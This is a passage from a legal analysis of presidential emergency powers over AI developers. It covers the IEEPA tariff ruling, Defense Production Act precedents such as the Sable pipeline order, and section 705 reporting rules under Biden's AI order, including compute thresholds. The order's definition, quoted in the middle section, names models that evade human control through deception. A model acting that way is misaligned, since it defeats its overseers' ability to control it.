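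Gorsuch also argued that the doctrine is much older than its name. English and American courts had long refused to find extraordinary powers in general instructions to an agent. In 1786 Lord Mansfield ruled that a company of cutlers could not seize badly made forks from a member, because Parliament had given it broad authority over its trade but no express power of forfeiture. In 1841 another English court held that a mine manager could not borrow on the owner's credit without express authority, even in a sudden emergency. In Gorsuch's view, this principle also explains Barrett's babysitter example, because the sitter acts for the parents.

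Barrett answered that she had never claimed common sense alone could explain the cases. She asked why courts should interfere if the Constitution allows Congress to delegate a power.

In a concession that matters a good deal for AI, Gorsuch agreed that the doctrine does not apply when a president uses only his own constitutional powers, and that it may have less force where those powers overlap with Congress's. He gave command of the armed forces as an example.

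### The dissents and the tariffs of the 1970s

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought IEEPA's text clearly covered tariffs. His best evidence came from two episodes shortly before Congress passed the law.

In August 1971 President Richard Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on almost all imports. He cited trade laws at the time, but when importers sued, government lawyers also relied on IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which since 1941 had included the same power to "regulate" importation. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals upheld the surcharge on that basis in *United States v. Yoshida International* (1975). Two years later Congress used the same language in IEEPA. Kavanaugh asked why Congress would reuse words that a president and a court had just taken to cover tariffs if it wanted to exclude tariffs.

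In 1975 President Gerald Ford imposed fees on imported oil under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fees in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), although "adjust the imports" doesn't mention fees. Kavanaugh saw no real difference between adjusting imports and regulating them.

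Roberts answered that *Yoshida* could not settle what the phrase meant because it was a single, expressly limited decision from a specialized court below the Supreme Court. The House committee that mentioned *Yoshida* in its report also complained there that presidents had turned the 1917 Act into something quite different from what Congress had envisioned. This complaint weakens Kavanaugh's argument. He is right that Congress knew about the Nixon surcharge, but that does not show that it adopted the court's reading.

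*Algonquin* is harder to dismiss. Roberts distinguished it because Section 232 lets the president take such action as he "deems necessary" and a nearby provision mentions duties. Kavanaugh objected that the 1976 Court had relied on neither point. He seems right about the provision on duties but less so about the "deems necessary" wording, which Justice Thurgood Marshall quoted in his opinion for the Court as a sign that the president could choose among methods.

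Kavanaugh also argued again for a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine. He thought Roberts had exaggerated Congress's helplessness, because a president needs money from Congress every year to carry out tariffs. That check would be weaker for an AI order, because collecting tariffs takes a large customs service, while a letter telling one company to cut off its foreign users costs the government very little.

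Thomas also argued separately that Congress cannot delegate the power to make rules that take away a person's life, liberty or property, but can delegate most other powers freely. Because he regards importing as a privilege, he had no constitutional objection to the tariffs.

### Which parts bind other courts

The Congressional Research Service notes that only the parts of Roberts's opinion with majority support are the opinion of the Court. Judges may find the rest persuasive, but they are not bound by it.

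| Position | Justices | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation does not include tariffs | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson | Yes |
| The major questions doctrine applies, with no exception for emergency statutes | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No |
| Ordinary interpretation settles the case without the doctrine | Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No |
| IEEPA authorizes tariffs, and the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs | Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | No |

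The point about emergency statutes is stronger than it appears in the table. Six justices had rejected a similar government argument in *Nebraska*. That decision binds lower courts, although it concerned a different law.

### What the president could still do

The president responded with an executive order, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. Within hours, the Leadership Now Project reports, the administration had imposed replacement tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 allows a temporary surcharge for serious balance-of-payments deficits, with the 15 percent and 150-day limits that Roberts had mentioned. A surcharge that began in February would expire in July unless Congress extended it.

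Kavanaugh listed other laws that might support most of the tariffs. Section 232 requires the Commerce Department to investigate a threat to national security. Section 201 of the 1974 Act requires a finding that imports have seriously injured an American industry or threaten to, and section 301 covers unfair trade practices. Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 applies to countries that discriminate against American commerce. In his view, the president had merely "checked the wrong statutory box". The majority gave no instructions on refunds, and Kavanaugh expected the process to be a mess.

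A president who loses under one statute may therefore simply continue the policy under another, if Congress has written others that fit. Several were available for tariffs. A president who lost a case over foreign access to a model could likewise try export controls in place of IEEPA, or the reverse, but would have far fewer alternatives after losing a case over a training run inside the United States.

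IEEPA remains powerful. Both sides accepted that a president can use it to impose quotas or ban all imports from a country, and Kagan gave quotas and quarantines as examples of regulating imports. The president can also use licenses to carry out the Act's powers, and Kavanaugh pointed out that a license fee can amount to a tariff. After this ruling, a president who charged substantial fees for IEEPA licenses would invite the same challenge.

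### Orders that raise no revenue

The holding on tariffs does not directly apply to most orders a president might give an AI developer, because those orders would raise no money. If a president in a declared emergency forbade a developer to sell remote access to customers in a hostile country, the verb "prohibit" would cover the order, the customers would be foreign, and the Treasury would collect nothing. The ruling would give the developer almost no help, and Roberts's broad definition of "regulate" might even help the government. If the president instead allowed the sales but demanded a share of the price, the order would look like a tax. It would also run into the constitutional ban on export taxes if remote access counts as an export.

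An order requiring developers to get a federal license before training any frontier model would be much harder to defend under IEEPA. The majority described the Act's verbs as tools for sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and a developer training a model in Texas for American customers fits neither description. That passage explains the tariff holding and does not set a rule for every future order, but a developer could use the same kinds of evidence that defeated the tariffs, such as the neighboring words in the statute and how earlier presidents had used it.

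The Court's reasoning on *Algonquin* may help the government defend orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Roberts contrasted IEEPA with section 232, where Congress let the president do what he "deems necessary", and the DPA's allocation power has similar wording. But the public health law in the eviction case also let officials judge what was necessary, and the government lost. Such wording probably helps the government mainly when the order resembles what Congress had in mind.

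The justices are split over the major questions doctrine, so it may not help a developer challenging an AI order. If the Court saw the order as domestic regulation, six justices would probably be willing to apply the doctrine, since Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito object to it only in foreign affairs and security. If the Court saw the order as a matter of national security, those three would not apply it, and Gorsuch might apply it with less force. Kagan's group would not use it in either case. Thomas also thinks Congress cannot delegate, even in clear words, the power to make rules for interstate trade that the government enforces with fines or prison. A developer facing an order about its American business might therefore win his vote on a ground that no other justice adopted in the tariff case.

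A developer's lawyers would be wise to argue first from the statute's ordinary meaning, because that was the only argument all six justices in the majority accepted in the tariff case.

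## What the Defense Production Act allows and how it has been used

The tariff ruling rested partly on how earlier presidents had used IEEPA. The DPA has a longer and more varied record. Presidents since Truman have applied it to steel, jet aircraft, natural gas, face masks and oil. Most often they paid companies to produce more or required them to fill government orders first. They seldom made a company build something it did not already make, and courts have rarely had to decide whether the Act allows this.

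### What survives of the 1950 Act

The original Act had seven parts, called titles, and Congress let four of them expire in 1953. According to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, those four had let the president requisition private property, cap prices and wages, force settlements in labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate credit. The requisition title included the seizure procedure that Truman's lawyers had called too cumbersome for the steel crisis. A president who wants to take over a company's property now needs authority from another statute.

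Titles I, III and VII of the Act remain. Title I contains the powers to give orders, most of them in section 101. *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (Dodge and Tucker 2026), a paper from the progressive Roosevelt Institute, lists the findings the president must make before using each power.

| Provision | What the president may do | What the president must find first |
|---|---|---|
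| 101(a)(1), priorities | Make companies perform chosen contracts and orders ahead of others | That this is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense |
| 101(a)(2), allocation | Allocate materials, services and facilities | That this is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense |
| 101(b), civilian market | Control the general distribution of a material among civilian buyers | That the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that no less painful way exists |
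| 101(c), energy | Use both powers to maximize domestic energy supplies | For materials, services and facilities, that they are scarce, critical and essential to energy activity, and that no reasonable alternative exists |

An official uses the priorities power by attaching a rating to a contract. A DO rating puts the order ahead of all unrated work, and the rarer DX rating puts it ahead of DO orders too. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers. In 2020 the Defense Department estimated that it used this power about 300,000 times a year. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier refuse a rated order for an item it does not supply, which helps explain why the government has rarely used the Act to force companies to invent things.

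The allocation power is worded more broadly. The president may allocate materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such ..." as he thinks necessary. "Materials" include products, components and related technical information. "Facilities" are buildings and other improvements to land, along with services relating to their use. "Services" include any effort needed to develop, produce or use an industrial resource or a "critical technology item", and the president decides which technologies are critical. A president could therefore designate frontier AI as a critical technology and argue that developing or running a model is a service. It is harder to say what allocating that service would mean.

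Under section 707, companies are not liable for damages or penalties for any act that results from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

Title III lets the government fund companies through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to purchase, although the Hudson Institute found that agencies have mostly given grants. Congress put about $952 million into the DPA Fund for fiscal years 2010 to 2019 and at least $4.4 billion for 2020 to 2025.

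Title VII defines the act's terms, lets the president demand information, and gives antitrust protection to voluntary agreements among companies. President Barack Obama used the power to demand information in 2011 to ask telecommunications companies about foreign-made equipment in their networks, and Biden relied on it for his 2023 order requiring AI developers to report information.

### How Congress widened "national defense"

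In 1950 the Act defined national defense as the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies "directly or indirectly concerned with the national defense", together with a program of military aid to allies. This definition was already loose, though it was still about defense.

After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress added an energy provision to section 101 of the Act, and in 1980 it amended the Act to link energy directly to national defense. It extended the Act to emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009. The 1994 change matters most for civilian crises because it lets a president use the Act to respond to a pandemic or a shortage unrelated to the military. The Act's wording also favors particular technologies. *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense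 Priority?* (Farber, 2026) discusses its support for renewable energy.

### Putting some orders ahead of others

During the Korean War, the Truman administration used the Act's allocation power to ration metals. From 1951 the Controlled Materials Plan allotted steel, copper and aluminum each quarter, first to military programs and then to civilian industries. No president has since allocated industrial goods on that scale. The government also used the Act to expand supply, and annual aluminum production rose from 720,000 tons in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954. Many lawsuits from those years concerned price ceilings, a power that ended in 1953, so they are of little use in judging an order today.

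The most important ruling on the Act's priorities power came out of the Vietnam War. McDonnell Douglas delivered about ninety jets to Eastern Air Lines a combined 7,426 days late, and blamed military work that had taken the engines, parts and workers it needed. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned the award. It held that the Act could excuse a manufacturer that had put military work first at officials' informal request, without a formal rated order, because Congress wanted to give the executive branch "great flexibility in molding its priorities policies". The ruling helps companies that cooperate, but the court did not have to decide what officials could do to one that refused.

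*Hercules v. United States* (1996) also arose from the Vietnam War. Chemical companies had made the herbicide Agent Orange under rated contracts, using a formula the military prescribed. Veterans sued over their illnesses, the manufacturers settled for $180 million, and two of them asked the government to pay them back. The Supreme Court refused, holding that section 707 gives a company immunity but does not oblige the government to reimburse it. The Court left open which kinds of liability the immunity covers.

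In the Act's older history, the Agent Orange orders came closest to dictating a product's design. But the companies already sold the herbicide's two active ingredients to farmers and other customers, and the Court did not need to decide whether the government could have compelled an unwilling company to make Agent Orange.

Later orders mostly changed which projects suppliers served first. In 1974 President Richard Nixon gave the Trans-Alaska Pipeline priority access to materials, and in 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave mine-resistant vehicles a DX rating so that they would get steel before other projects.

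The California gas orders of 2001 went further, because the suppliers did not want to sell. Six of them threatened to stop deliveries to Pacific Gas & Electric, which high wholesale prices had pushed toward bankruptcy. The Clinton administration ordered 27 suppliers to keep delivering on terms already agreed, arguing that military bases and NASA sites, as well as households, depended on the gas. The orders lapsed in less than three weeks, and no court ruled on them. Senator Phil Gramm, then chair of the Senate Banking Committee, called the DPA the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" and warned that officials could use national security as an excuse to fix problems caused by bad policy.

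In March 2020 Trump directed health officials to use the priorities power on General Motors, and the government placed a rated order for 30,000 ventilators. GM had already begun preparing to build a model designed by Ventec, a small ventilator company, so the order did not compel it to redesign a product. The government also placed rated orders for 3M's masks, and neither company sued.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop exporters from shipping certain masks and gloves until it had decided whether Americans needed them. This is an unusual precedent for using the DPA as an export control. Prosecutors also charged some sellers under the Act's separate ban on hoarding. One seller, Krikor Topouzian, challenged the charges, but a federal judge in Illinois let the case proceed in 2021.

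During the 2022 infant formula shortage, the Biden administration used the priorities power to order suppliers of ingredients and equipment to serve formula makers before other customers. This gave private companies the priority that usually goes to the Pentagon. It also led to no notable lawsuit.

### The meat plants

In April 2020, after COVID-19 outbreaks closed several slaughterhouses, Trump signed an order under the DPA to keep meat and poultry plants open. The industry had asked for the order, according to Dodge and Tucker. Workers and their families sued Tyson Foods under state law, saying it had failed to protect employees from the virus, and Tyson argued that the federal order overrode those claims.

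Two federal trial judges agreed with Tyson, in *Reed v. Tyson Foods* (2021) and *Johnson v. Tyson Foods* (2022). The judge in *Johnson* held that the allocation power let the president require plants to stay open and that it displaced injury claims under state law. The government now cites both decisions as proof that allocating can mean compelling production.

Two appeals court rulings make it hard to treat 2020 as a clear example of compelled production. Tyson had tried to move lawsuits from state to federal court by arguing that it had acted under federal direction. The Eighth Circuit rejected that argument in 2021, and the Fifth Circuit did so in 2022, finding that officials had encouraged Tyson to stay open but never ordered it to. Both rulings decided only which court should hear the cases.

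### Sable Offshore

The broadest test of Title I came in 2026, over an oil pipeline. In 2015 a line belonging to Plains All American Pipeline ruptured near Santa Barbara and spilled about 2,500 barrels, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*. Plains later signed a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement that required the state fire marshal to approve any restart. Sable Offshore took over the system in 2024 with a loan from ExxonMobil, which could reclaim the assets if production did not resume. State agencies and a state judge blocked the restart, so Sable asked the Energy Department to order it to operate.

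The legal groundwork was the Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated March 3. It makes three claims that would matter well beyond oil:

- The power to allocate services includes the power to allocate "productive capacity itself", so the president can compel production and is not confined to sharing out what already exists.
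- A valid DPA order overrides conflicting state law, and section 707 shields the company that obeys.
- Courts probably cannot review the finding that an order is necessary, because the Act leaves it to what the president "shall deem" necessary.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the order on March 13, and oil was moving the next day. By May the line was carrying about 30,000 barrels a day, according to the Justice Department (2026).

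The first claim has respectable historical support. The Senate report on the 1950 bill, which Dodge and Tucker quote, said that the priorities and allocation powers could stop or reduce production of an item, divert an industry from one product to another and allocate "productive facilities". But the report's examples mostly involve steering scarce resources, and none involves ordering an idle facility to start up. The government's own regulations define allocation as control of the "distribution" of materials, services or facilities. Congress also addressed expanding production separately, in Title III, where it relied on money.

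The second claim has a similar problem. Title III lets the government act "without regard to the limitations of existing law", but Title I has no such phrase. Dodge and Tucker accept that a priority order must override some state law, since it forces a supplier to break other contracts. They leave open how much further the override goes, for example whether it extends to environmental permits.

Three judges considered the order within five months. In April, Judge Donna Geck of the Santa Barbara Superior Court ruled that it did not require her to lift her injunction against the restart, as E&E News' *California judge restricts offshore oil company despite Trump administration intervention* reported. In July, a federal judge, Dolly Gee, dismissed Sable's suit against Santa Barbara County over denied permits. Gee thought Sable needed to show an existing contract that would have to give way to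 one with priority under the order, and it had not done so. She did not decide whether the DPA overrides state law.

Judge Stephen Wilson, who sits on the same federal court as Gee, ruled largely for the government on August 19. He held that the Act implicitly authorizes the president to override state law, and that state vetoes would "neuter the force of the act", Legal Newsline reported. He barred California's parks department from suing to stop the pipeline and moved oversight under the consent decree to a federal agency.

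Wilson also fined Sable $1.449 million for restarting without the approval the consent decree required. The Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that a DPA order could override penalties for violating a consent decree. But Wilson found "no reasonable interpretation" under which section 707 excuses a company from violating a federal court's order, according to KEYT's *Federal Judge Modifies Prior Court Agreement to Allow Continued Oil Production Locally*.

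California appealed to the Ninth Circuit at once. Legal experts interviewed for *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) could not recall a federal appeals court ever deciding whether the DPA overrides state regulation of energy projects. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, said no court had read the Act as broadly as Wilson did, and that after *Loper Bright* the government's new interpretation deserves no deference. James Coleman, a law professor, was unsure how the appeal would go.

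The appeal may also have to settle the question about section 707 that the Supreme Court left open in *Hercules*. The lower court had tied the section's immunity to liability that arises from putting one order ahead of another. Wilson wrote that he disagreed if this meant the immunity never covers injury claims. The answer would matter a good deal to a company that the government compelled to supply a risky product.

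Sable wanted the order, so nobody in that litigation argued on behalf of an unwilling company. The meat industry had also asked for its order, and GM had already started work on ventilators before it received one. The gas suppliers of 2001 did object, but they only had to keep selling what they already sold. None of these cases decided whether the government can use the Act to make an unwilling AI developer build a new version of its model.

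### Paying companies to produce

Title III leads to fewer lawsuits, because the companies that receive the money have little reason to sue and others usually struggle to show that a grant injured them, but it is more politically contested. Under Obama, the Navy spent $30 million on biofuels, which Senator John McCain called an "alarming departure" from the Act's traditional use. In June 2022 Biden declared heat pumps, insulation, solar components and electrical transformers essential to the national defense. The Energy Department later awarded $169 million to heat pump factories, out of $500 million that Congress had provided for DPA purposes in the Inflation Reduction Act.

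Trump has used the same method for different fuels. Republicans put $1 billion for DPA purchases into their July 2025 budget law with almost no instructions, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The administration has set aside up to $425 million of it for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland. In October it added $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York that state officials oppose. Several of the announcements were made in districts with contested elections. In September, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* gave the interior secretary energy powers under the Act alongside the energy secretary, and either may act alone.

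The Act still serves its original purpose. In June 2026 Trump used it to increase weapons supplies after the war with Iran had run down American stocks, including interceptor missiles, as reported in The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

### Whether "national defense" still limits anything

Biden's use of the Act for heat pumps and Trump's use of it for coal plants are the best evidence for Grabow's objection. If the same phrase covers solar panels under one president and coal exports under the next, it is hard to name a large industry that it excludes. Judges rarely question such findings, so they are unlikely to set a limit.

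The argument for these uses is that Congress made the phrase broad on purpose. It voted to add energy, emergencies, infrastructure and homeland security, and it has kept renewing the Act while presidents used it in public and controversial ways. Dodge and Tucker regard the Sable order as a handout to a campaign donor, but they still think abandoning the Act would be short-sighted because the country will need it in later crises.

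Congress seems to have understood how its amendments to the definition of national defense would affect the purposes for which a president may act. But the amendments did not change what he may do, and the power to allocate is still the one Congress granted in 1950. A frontier model that the military uses would easily meet the definition, so a developer's lawyers would do better to challenge what the government claims it can order under the words "priority" and "allocate".

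### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Act is temporary and expires in December 2026 unless Congress extends it. Congress had renewed it more than fifty times by 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014). If the temporary provisions lapse, the president loses the power to issue new priority and allocation orders, make Title III investments and demand information. A few provisions are permanent, including the antitrust protection for voluntary agreements, the review of foreign takeovers, and section 707.

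The debate over renewing the Act has so far been largely about defense manufacturing. The Hudson Institute describes disagreements over whether spending under the Act has expanded industry or only filled gaps, and whether the armed services committees should take over oversight of the Act from the banking committees, which have had it since 1950.

If Congress renews Title I unchanged after the Sable order and Hegseth's threat against Anthropic, government lawyers in a future AI case can argue that Congress knew how the president reads the Act and accepted it. Justice Kavanaugh made a similar argument about Nixon's import surcharge in the tariff case, but it did not persuade the majority. A short extension passed to keep the law from expiring would be even weaker evidence that Congress accepted the president's reading. Congress could avoid the argument by stating in the renewal whether the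 government may use Title I to make a company change its product.

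## Ordering developers to report on their models

Biden's 2023 AI order relied on Section 705 of the DPA, in Title VII, which lets the president demand information. This power is less forceful than the allocation power behind the Sable pipeline because it does not let him make a company build, sell or withhold anything. An order to report is therefore the easiest kind of DPA order to defend in court.

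### What section 705 allows

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from "any person," not just military contractors, by regulation, subpoena or other means. He can require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president demand only information that is, in the president's discretion, necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes information for "industry studies" of whether the country's industrial base can support the national defense. The president must also issue regulations ensuring that, before an inquiry starts, officials define its scope and purpose and confirm that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

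If a company defies a subpoena, a federal judge can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, with the same $10,000 fine and one-year prison term that apply to rated orders. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

Officials may not disclose information that the company asks them to keep confidential, unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defense. The section doesn't make clear whether Commerce may pass a company's answers to other agencies. Until 1992 it expressly barred sharing old price-control records with most other agencies, but nothing similar covers today's reports.

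The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally uses this power to survey industries that matter to the military. The Defense Department, NASA or another agency requests a study, and the bureau sends companies questions about employment, finances, production, research and suppliers. The results help officials compare companies' performance and spot declines in manufacturing, according to a proposed Commerce rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Some surveys include a few unusual questions for the agency that requested them.

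### What Biden's order demanded

Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological and other weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

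Section 4.2 of the order covered four subjects:

- **Training:** current and planned work, and the measures protecting it from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights:** who owns and holds them, and how the company guards them.
- **Red-team tests:** the results of deliberate attempts to find dangerous behavior in a model, and what the company did in response.
- **Computing clusters:** the existence, location and total power of any very large group of linked machines, whoever owned it.

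Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. An operation is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. The duty also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days, though real training runs are much slower.

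In the same section of the order, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreigners who rented their machines to train large models. He cited IEEPA and an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks. IEEPA suited these rules because the customers were foreign, but the government needed a different legal basis to require reports on a domestic developer's own training run.

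The bureau issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, a company would have to report any training run above 10^26 operations, or any qualifying cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this each quarter for the next seven quarters. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds and that the reports would take a combined 5,000 hours a year.

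The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. No court had ruled on the reporting requirement by then. The revocation removed Biden's instruction but left section 705 intact, and Commerce's general authority to conduct these surveys comes from a separate 2012 order. The department could therefore survey AI developers again without new legislation.

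### Whether the demand served the Act

In the Mercatus Center paper *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) argues that Biden went beyond the statute. Earlier presidents mostly used the DPA to get physical goods in a crisis, while Biden used it to collect information about dangers that had not yet materialized. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for limited government, makes a similar case in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. The group sees little connection between AI and national defense and warns that reporting could become a "backdoor licensing regime".

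The objection that there is no shortage is weak, because Congress required a finding of scarcity for some Title I powers, such as control of the civilian market, but not for section 705. Doubts that frontier AI is relevant to national defense are also weaker now. The National Taxpayers Union cited an unclaimed $5 million prize for an AI that could match a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad, but AI systems have since passed that level. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 also makes it hard to argue that frontier models are irrelevant to the military.

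Mehra cites the order's concern with discrimination, fraud and lost jobs as evidence that the order was not really about defense. But those passages come from the opening sections, which set policy for the whole order. Section 4.2's own stated purpose was to ensure that safe and reliable AI would be continuously available, including for national defense and critical infrastructure.

A better objection is that the government seemed to want the information in order to supervise safety. When it announced the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the reports vital for ensuring that models "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". The DPA gives Commerce no general power to set safety standards for commercial software, so reports meant to enforce such standards would not help administer the Act.

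The government's best answer is in the reasons it published with the proposed rule, which connect the questions to decisions it might make under the DPA:

| What the government wanted to know | Its reason | How well the reason fits section 705 |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies can build these models, and what they are building | To decide whether to stimulate development for defense use | Very well, since this is an ordinary industry study |
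| How companies train models and test their reliability | To know which models military suppliers can safely use | Well, for models that those suppliers might use |
| How companies protect their models from attack | To know which models are secure enough to rely on | Well, for the same models |
| Whether a model could help someone make weapons or launch cyberattacks | To decide whether defenses need investment | Less well, because the question is mainly about a threat and only indirectly about what industry can supply |

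The last reason has some support because the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. A model that could help attack the power grid is relevant to that. But the same reasoning would let Commerce demand information about almost any dangerous product, and a judge might ask what would limit it.

A developer could also argue that the government's stated reasons were a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. That evidence was unusually strong, however. In the case of AI reporting, Commerce had openly discussed both safety and industrial capacity, and an agency may have more than one reason for asking a question.

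The proposed rule's permanence is a separate difficulty. Section 705 helps the government by letting the president require reports by regulation, but it does not say whether the reports may recur indefinitely. The requirement to define the scope and purpose of each inquiry fits a bounded study better than an open-ended duty to answer whatever the bureau asks each quarter. Some supporters wanted the rule to go further. In a submission from the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) recommended broader reporting, a confidential channel for workers to pass on information, and a registry of large groups of chips. Each addition would make the program look less like a survey and more like AI regulation.

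### Is a reporting rule a major question?

The low cost of compliance would help the government under the major questions doctrine. Even at $1,000 an hour, the 5,000 hours would cost a company $5 million a year, a ten-thousandth of the $50 billion that Ward suggests might be enough to invoke the doctrine. A developer would have to rely instead on AI's political importance or on the value of the secrets it had to reveal, and the Supreme Court has never treated a demand for confidential information as a major question because of the information's value.

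Commerce has long used section 705 for surveys, and Obama's 2011 inquiry into foreign telecommunications equipment shows that it can cover security risks in civilian networks. But requiring companies to report continuously on what they plan to build, and to share the results of tests for biological weapons risks, was new. Although the bureau has experience studying industries, the order relied on the National Institute of Standards and Technology for guidance on red-team testing.

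Congress strengthened the government's case for collecting information when it added industry studies to section 705 in 2003, but it has not added a power to approve models. The proposed rule did not require companies to wait for permission before training or releasing a model, so calling it a licensing regime was an exaggeration. That objection would be much stronger if a later rule made companies wait until Commerce was satisfied with their answers, because section 705 lets officials obtain information but not block a product.

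### Compelled disclosure and company secrets

Developers could object on constitutional grounds even if section 705 covers the demand. Courts have allowed agencies to demand business records fairly freely since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the Supreme Court required only that an inquiry fall within the agency's authority, that the demand be reasonably definite and that the information be relevant. But in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if a business refused to let them in. The same limit probably applies to inspecting a data center under section 705.

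The First Amendment also restricts the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer would have a weaker case against having to report privately how much computing power it used, which is a fact, and a better one if Commerce demanded its opinion on whether its model was too dangerous. A reporting demand can be unconstitutional even if the reports stay private. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities privately name their major donors. But that case was about freedom of association, which a question about training runs hardly affects.

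Trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, as the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over data that a pesticide maker had given to regulators. The Court held that disclosure could be a taking if the company had submitted the data under a legal promise of confidentiality, but not if it had known that the law allowed disclosure. Under section 705, information is confidential unless the president lifts that protection. If the president published a developer's test results, the developer could sue for compensation, but the government would answer that the developer had known of the exception.

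### Why the 10^26 threshold would now miss most Claude models

When Commerce proposed its rule in 2024, it said the threshold was higher than all or virtually all models then in use had reached. The rule was meant to catch the next generation. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That article drew on *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic's chief science officer published on December 4, 2026. The operation counts include the later rounds of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The proposed rule also counted those rounds, so the numbers are comparable.

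The 2024 rule applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If it were in force, a developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 3 × 10^25 for later rounds would not have to report the model, however capable it was, because the total would be only 9 × 10^25. The company would have to report a larger model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations. But if it then found training methods that were three times as efficient, it could build an equally capable model with exactly 10^26 operations and would not have to report it.

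Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, used roughly these larger numbers in reasoning about Claude Fable 5. Nesov also pointed out that "most" leaves room for the biggest Claude models to exceed the threshold. A single large run might open the rest of a company's work to questions, because the rule would have let the bureau ask a company that had reported one run about its other dual-use models, and the definition of those models included no minimum number of operations. The company could answer that Commerce had said it intended the requirements for models above the threshold. A large cluster would also trigger a report, even if every model trained on it stayed below 10^26. The rule would be least effective with a company that rented its machines and never made a run above the threshold.

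Biden's order told Commerce to update the threshold regularly, but lowering it would bring in more companies, including some with nothing dangerous to report. Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers base voluntary limits partly on it. But Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as coding and solving science problems. A company could make a model much more capable in that stage without changing its pretraining loss.

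### A demand that fits the statute better

Section 705 applies to any person, so it doesn't require a technical threshold. Commerce could send a survey to the companies whose models the military and its suppliers use or might need, as it did in January 2024 with the companies it had identified as developers. The survey would be easier to defend if the Defense Department had asked for it and each question informed a decision that the DPA lets the president make.

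| Question for the developer | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|
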